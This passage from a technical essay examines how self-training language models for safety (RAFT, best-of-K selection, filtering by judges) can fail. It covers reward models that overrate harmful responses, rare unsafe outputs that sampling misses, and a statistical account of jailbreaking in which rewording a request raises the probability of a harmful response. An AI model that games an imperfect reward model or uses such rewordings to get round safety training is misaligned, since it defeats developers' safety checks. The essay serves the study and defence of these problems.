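As K grows, the left-hand term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response, but the right-hand term grows because the sample is also more likely to contain one that the reward model badly overrates. The best K is an intermediate value that depends on the prompt, so a trainer can't easily know it.

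Huang and colleagues also prove that every method that works by sampling and scoring has a worst-case shortfall of at least $\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. For a judge that only labels responses safe or unsafe, $\varepsilon^2$ is the share it labels incorrectly. If safe responses become 100 times rarer, this share must be 100 times smaller to keep the bound the same, which agrees with the simpler arithmetic above.

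In a test of best-of-K on GSM8K with a general-purpose reward model, accuracy rose and then fell as K increased, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

These results concern choosing a response for a user, but RAFT trains on the same choices. Because repeated rounds multiply the selection, a trainer who never samples more than eight responses can still pass the point where accuracy falls. Suppose that 1% of responses are safe, and that 0.1% are harmful responses to which the reward model mistakenly gives the highest scores of all. With K = 8 and perfect copying, the model's responses develop as follows:

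| Round | Same as choosing once from | Safe | Harmful, scored correctly | Harmful, overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1% | 98.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 8 | 7.7% | 91.5% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 64 | 44.5% | 49.3% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 512 | 59.6% | 0.3% | 40.1% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 1.7% | 0% | 98.3% |

The average score rises in every round, even the fourth, when almost all the safe responses disappear. The emoji that spread through Dong and colleagues' early RAFT run were a harmless example of the same problem.

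Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious selection algorithm. It accepts responses with a probability that rises in proportion to how far their score exceeds a cut-off, rather than always taking the top one. This limits how much more common any one response can become. In their experiments, the algorithm's accuracy rarely fell as the number of samples grew. The limit protects against rare, overrated responses, but it would also slow the rise of rare safe ones, because the trainer can't tell from the reward model alone which high scores are mistakes.

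### Prompts that drop out of the training set

The average safety of the training set can also be misleading, because the set may leave out the prompts with which the model most needs help. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of responding safely to each of 900 unsafe prompts and a 0.01% chance for each of another 100. The trainer samples eight responses to each prompt and keeps one that the judge passes, if there is one. With a perfect judge, every response in the training set will be safe, but the set will contain about 749 of the easier prompts and probably none of the harder ones.

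With the judge from the earlier example, which passes 5% of unsafe responses, some of the harder prompts come back:

| Safe-response rate of the prompts | Prompts | Responses kept | Safe share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 900 | 789 | 83% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 34 | 0.2% |
| All prompts | 1,000 | 823 | 79% |

An average of 79% is only slightly below 83%, so it doesn't show that nearly all the responses kept for the harder prompts are harmful. The model's average safety can also improve a great deal without any improvement on these prompts. If training brought the easier group to 99% and didn't affect the rest, the overall rate would rise from 18% to 89%.

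Researchers have observed this tilt outside safety. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) compared the data that models generated for their own training with the original data and found that the generated data leaned towards easy queries. It notes that DART-Math's developers found the same bias. Rebalancing the data towards the underrepresented queries helped, particularly with only one or two sampled responses per query.

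Rebalancing needs at least some good responses to the hard prompts, so some safety researchers start from the prompts that thresholding would discard. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes UnsafeChain, which collects hard prompts that first drew unsafe outputs and creates corrected responses to them.

In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning and had become less safe through training on mathematics and code. Sampling directly from such a model can yield few acceptable responses to harmful prompts. To keep these prompts without a teacher model, they used context distillation, with an instruction stating that the prompt was harmful and that the model should refuse. They removed any response that a separate safety classifier judged unsafe, then fine-tuned the model on the rest, together with its ordinary responses to harmless prompts.

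An instruction like this also increases the share of accepted responses that are safe. If it raises the safe-response rate from 1% to 60%, then 97% of the responses accepted by the judge with a 5% error rate are safe, up from 16%.

The results for two of the models were:

| Test | Qwen3-0.6B before | After | Qwen3-1.7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, HarmBench | 68.4% | 40.4% | 52.7% | 28.7% |
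| Harmful responses, StrongREJECT | 66.5% | 33.9% | 36.1% | 9.6% |
| Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | 52.8% | 38.0% | 51.1% | 29.2% |
| Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts | 5.2% | 6.4% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Average reasoning score | 45.0 | 44.0 | 64.9 | 64.4 |

The method also produced safer models than filtering responses sampled without the instruction. This is good evidence that self-training can work when safe responses to the plain prompt are scarce, as long as the trainer can get them with another prompt. But the smaller model still gave harmful responses to at least a third of the prompts in each of the three tests.

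Lee and colleagues also show why a model's own safe responses are attractive training data. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the starting model's responses that the filter accepts, and let $\pi_0^+$ be the starting model's distribution restricted to those responses. For any distribution $r$ that contains only accepted responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, \pi_0^+)$$

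The model's own accepted responses make the last term zero, so they require the smallest possible change. Responses written under the refusal instruction or by a teacher have somewhat different proportions, so they require a larger change. The $-\log\alpha$ term remains in every case. It is 0.2 if the filter accepts 80% of the responses and 4.6 if it accepts 1%, so when safe responses are rare, using the model's own words reduces the total change by a smaller fraction.

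### A narrower range each round

Each round of selection leaves less variety for later rounds to select from. Suppose half of a model's safe responses to the shoplifting prompt are stock refusals and half mention a food bank, and the reward model scores the stock refusals slightly higher. A group of eight safe responses has a 99.6% chance of including at least one stock refusal. If the model learned to copy the selected responses perfectly, one round would therefore cut the food bank responses from 50% to 0.4%. If the developer then changed the reward model to favor more helpful refusals, only about 3% of groups of eight would contain a food bank response to select.

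*Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* measured a similar effect by comparing generated and original data on difficulty, response length and perplexity. The distribution narrowed with each iteration, which held back performance on challenging queries. Drawing more samples per query reduced the problem, and performance then kept improving over more iterations. Xiong and colleagues also saw entropy fall in RAFT, which is consistent with this narrowing. Neither study looked at safety, so we don't know how fast the variety of refusals shrinks.

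Lee and colleagues sample all their data once, from a frozen copy of the starting model, so their samples don't become less varied over successive rounds. But a single pass also misses the compounding improvement that lets RAFT raise a safe-response rate from 1% to 99%. A trainer who relies on that improvement has to run several rounds and keep the samples varied enough for the later ones.

### When the model is its own judge

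Some developers also let the model score its own outputs. This can't add information that the model doesn't have, but *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains how it can still help. Models are often better at recognising a good response than at producing one, so self-training can "sharpen" a model by moving probability towards the responses it already rates highly. The model then no longer needs many samples to give its best response.

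Their simplest algorithm is close to one round of RAFT. It samples several responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest self-reward and fine-tunes on it. For the theory, they use the log-probability of the whole response as the self-reward, so the aim is to make the model give its single most likely response $y^*(x)$. The cost depends on how often the starting model already does so:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \operatorname{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

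They prove that, for the hardest families of models, any algorithm that learns by sampling responses and reading off their probabilities needs a number of samples at least on the order of

$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}} \log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2\,(1 + \log(C_{\mathrm{cov}}/\epsilon))}$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of models under consideration and $\epsilon$ is the share of prompts on which the sharpened model may fail. The algorithm based on supervised fine-tuning nearly matches this bound, so poor coverage, and not a clumsy algorithm, causes the high cost.

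The coefficient averages $1/\pi_0$ over prompts, so a few difficult prompts can dominate it. If the best response has a probability of 20% on nine prompts in ten and 0.01% on the tenth, the coefficient is about 1,000. If the probability were 18% on every prompt, which is about the same average, the coefficient would be less than six.

Huang and colleagues show an exception to the lower bound. XPO, the exploration algorithm discussed earlier, can sharpen a model with fixed features without depending on coverage, whereas the fine-tuning method can need exponentially many samples. The result also requires the best response to be clearly more likely than the runner-up.

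In practice, self-judging brought moderate gains on reasoning tasks. With 50 samples per prompt, fine-tuning Phi3.5-Mini on its own most likely responses raised its accuracy on the MATH dataset by 19%, relative to greedy decoding before training. The gain was 12% on a logic test and 2% on GSM8K. Mistral-7B gained 9% on MATH, with a large margin of error. These figures somewhat overstate the gains because they come from the best checkpoint in each run.

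Sharpening need not make a model safer, because the self-reward may have nothing to do with safety. Any exact long, detailed answer has a tiny probability, so the single most likely response to a harmful request could be a short refusal, even in a model that usually complies. It could also be a short, useless fragment. Huang and colleagues saw accuracy fall in some cases because their self-reward gave higher scores to short responses. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes that bias, but in a model that usually complies, fluent compliance would then probably score highest.

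A developer would more likely ask the model whether its response is safe, but the model's judgment may be poor. In tests by Miao and colleagues, one model missed the risk in 55% of the cases in which it had answered unsafely. A judge that accepts 55% of unsafe responses and 95% of safe ones would raise the share of safe responses from 20% to 30%. If only 1% were safe to begin with, selection would barely help, raising the share to 1.7%.

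### Unsafe responses that nobody samples

Rare responses cause the same difficulty late in training. Once a model responds safely almost every time, its groups of samples contain only safe responses, so the trainer doesn't see the unsafe ones the model might still give once in 10,000 attempts.

In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out that standard reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only if it samples that output. Otherwise, the probability can fall only indirectly, when other responses become more likely or training against similar outputs generalises.

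They demonstrated this by training DistilGPT2, a small model, to complete the phrase "This man is a" without using offensive words. They limited the output to two tokens so they could calculate the exact probability of a bad completion. Standard methods lowered this probability quickly at first, then made little progress. Their method trains a second model to find low-reward outputs, then makes the first model less likely to produce them. It lowered the probability of bad completions much further than the standard methods did, with nearly the same average reward.

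RAFT depends even more on side effects, because it never trains directly against any response. In the idealised recursion with K = 8, an unsafe rate of 1% would fall to $10^{-16}$ in one round. But actual training uses a finite set of examples. A set of 10,000 kept responses that are all safe is consistent with any unsafe rate up to about 0.03%, so it provides no basis for learning a rate of one in a quadrillion rather than one in 5,000.

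The KL penalty can preserve unsafe responses. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) use this effect in a statistical account of jailbreaking, or rewording a request to get around a model's safety training. They split a prompt into a concept, such as building a bomb, and a query, the wording around it. They assume that the concept determines which responses are possible, while the query only changes their probabilities. Pretraining on harmful text makes some harmful responses possible, and training with a KL penalty leaves them possible, even if their probability is close to zero. An attacker can then search for a query that raises their probability again.

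Su and colleagues prove that a query that jailbreaks the model probably exists unless safety training has concentrated the model's responses very strongly on safe ones. The risk grows with the attacker's power to shift the model's response probabilities and with the number of harmful responses relative to safe ones. The theorem assumes the attacker has this power, so it can't show how easy jailbreaking is in practice.

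For harmful prompts, their remedy changes the KL penalty to compare the trained model with the starting model's responses to a safer version of the prompt, which asks for a response that meets ethical standards. The penalty then does much less to preserve harmful responses that are common under the plain prompt, and safe responses that are rare under that prompt become easier to learn. With direct preference optimization, this modestly reduced the average success rate of attacks, from 42.0% to 37.0% on the HarmBench test and from 28.4% to 20.9% on 100 AdvBench requests.

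Later work measured how common these rare responses are. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 plainly harmful requests to five models that had been through safety training. They compared one greedy response with 10,000 samples at a temperature of 1:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
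|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is very sensitive to judge error. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one in each set. Olmo's low figure suggests the judge was usually more reliable than that, but some of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B could still be false alarms. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can make mistakes.

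A small change in wording can make a rare response common. On one request for ways to spread xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated chance of about one in eight million of responding harmfully. The most effective of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised it to 28%. Eight samples of that paraphrase would reveal the problem 93% of the time, but a trainer who sampled only the original wording would almost certainly miss it. Sampling reworded prompts is therefore a way to find rare responses for use in training with little compute.

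Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the related problem that a model will face far more prompts than anyone can test. They estimate the probability of a harmful output for each prompt in a small set, fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extrapolate. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. The forecasts assume that later prompts resemble the tested ones, but a determined attacker can choose prompts that don't.

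### What a developer can measure before training

Before relying on self-training, a developer can measure the safe-response rate separately for each unsafe prompt. At 1,000 responses per prompt, testing 1,000 prompts requires a million responses, slightly more than Dong and colleagues drew in a full RAFT run. If none of the 1,000 responses to a prompt is safe, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. If that is so, a round with K = 32 would have at most about a 9% chance of finding a safe response to that prompt.

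Angell and colleagues' method could make this cheaper. To estimate the rate of rare harmful outputs, they add a direction to the model's activations that makes such outputs common, sample from the altered model $q$, and correct for the alteration. The same calculation should work for safe responses if the direction makes the model refuse more:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_0(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

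Here $h$ is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. If the altered model writes a particular refusal 1,000 times as often as the original does, that refusal counts as a thousandth of a safe response. For harmful outputs, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. Kissane and colleagues found that a refusal direction works in base models, which suggests that the reverse version is feasible. However, a base model's safe responses also include redirections and confused answers, which that direction might miss.

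The developer should then count the prompts with no safe response, because self-training on these has to depend on transfer, on a different prompt or on outside help. An unreliable judge can make this count meaningless. If the judge accepts 5% of unsafe responses, 99.4% of prompts will have at least one accepted response in 100, even if the model never responds safely. People can check the accepted responses, or the developer can correct the rate for the judge's known errors. If the judge accepts a share $A$ of all responses to a prompt, the safe-response rate is $(A - b)/(a - b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the shares of safe and unsafe responses it accepts. For the judge in the earlier examples, acceptance rates of 5.9% and 5.0% correspond to safe-response rates of 1% and zero, and telling them apart takes about 2,500 samples per prompt.

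It is therefore worth first measuring how often the judge passes this model's harmful responses to these prompts, because its overall accuracy on a public test is weak evidence of that rate. If only 1% of the model's responses are safe, the judge can pass at most about 0.1% of the unsafe ones for nine in ten accepted responses to be safe. Showing that a judge is this good would require labeling about 3,000 of the model's unsafe responses and finding that it passed none of them. The check would also need to be repeated during training, because each round leaves behind more of the harmful responses that the judge misses.
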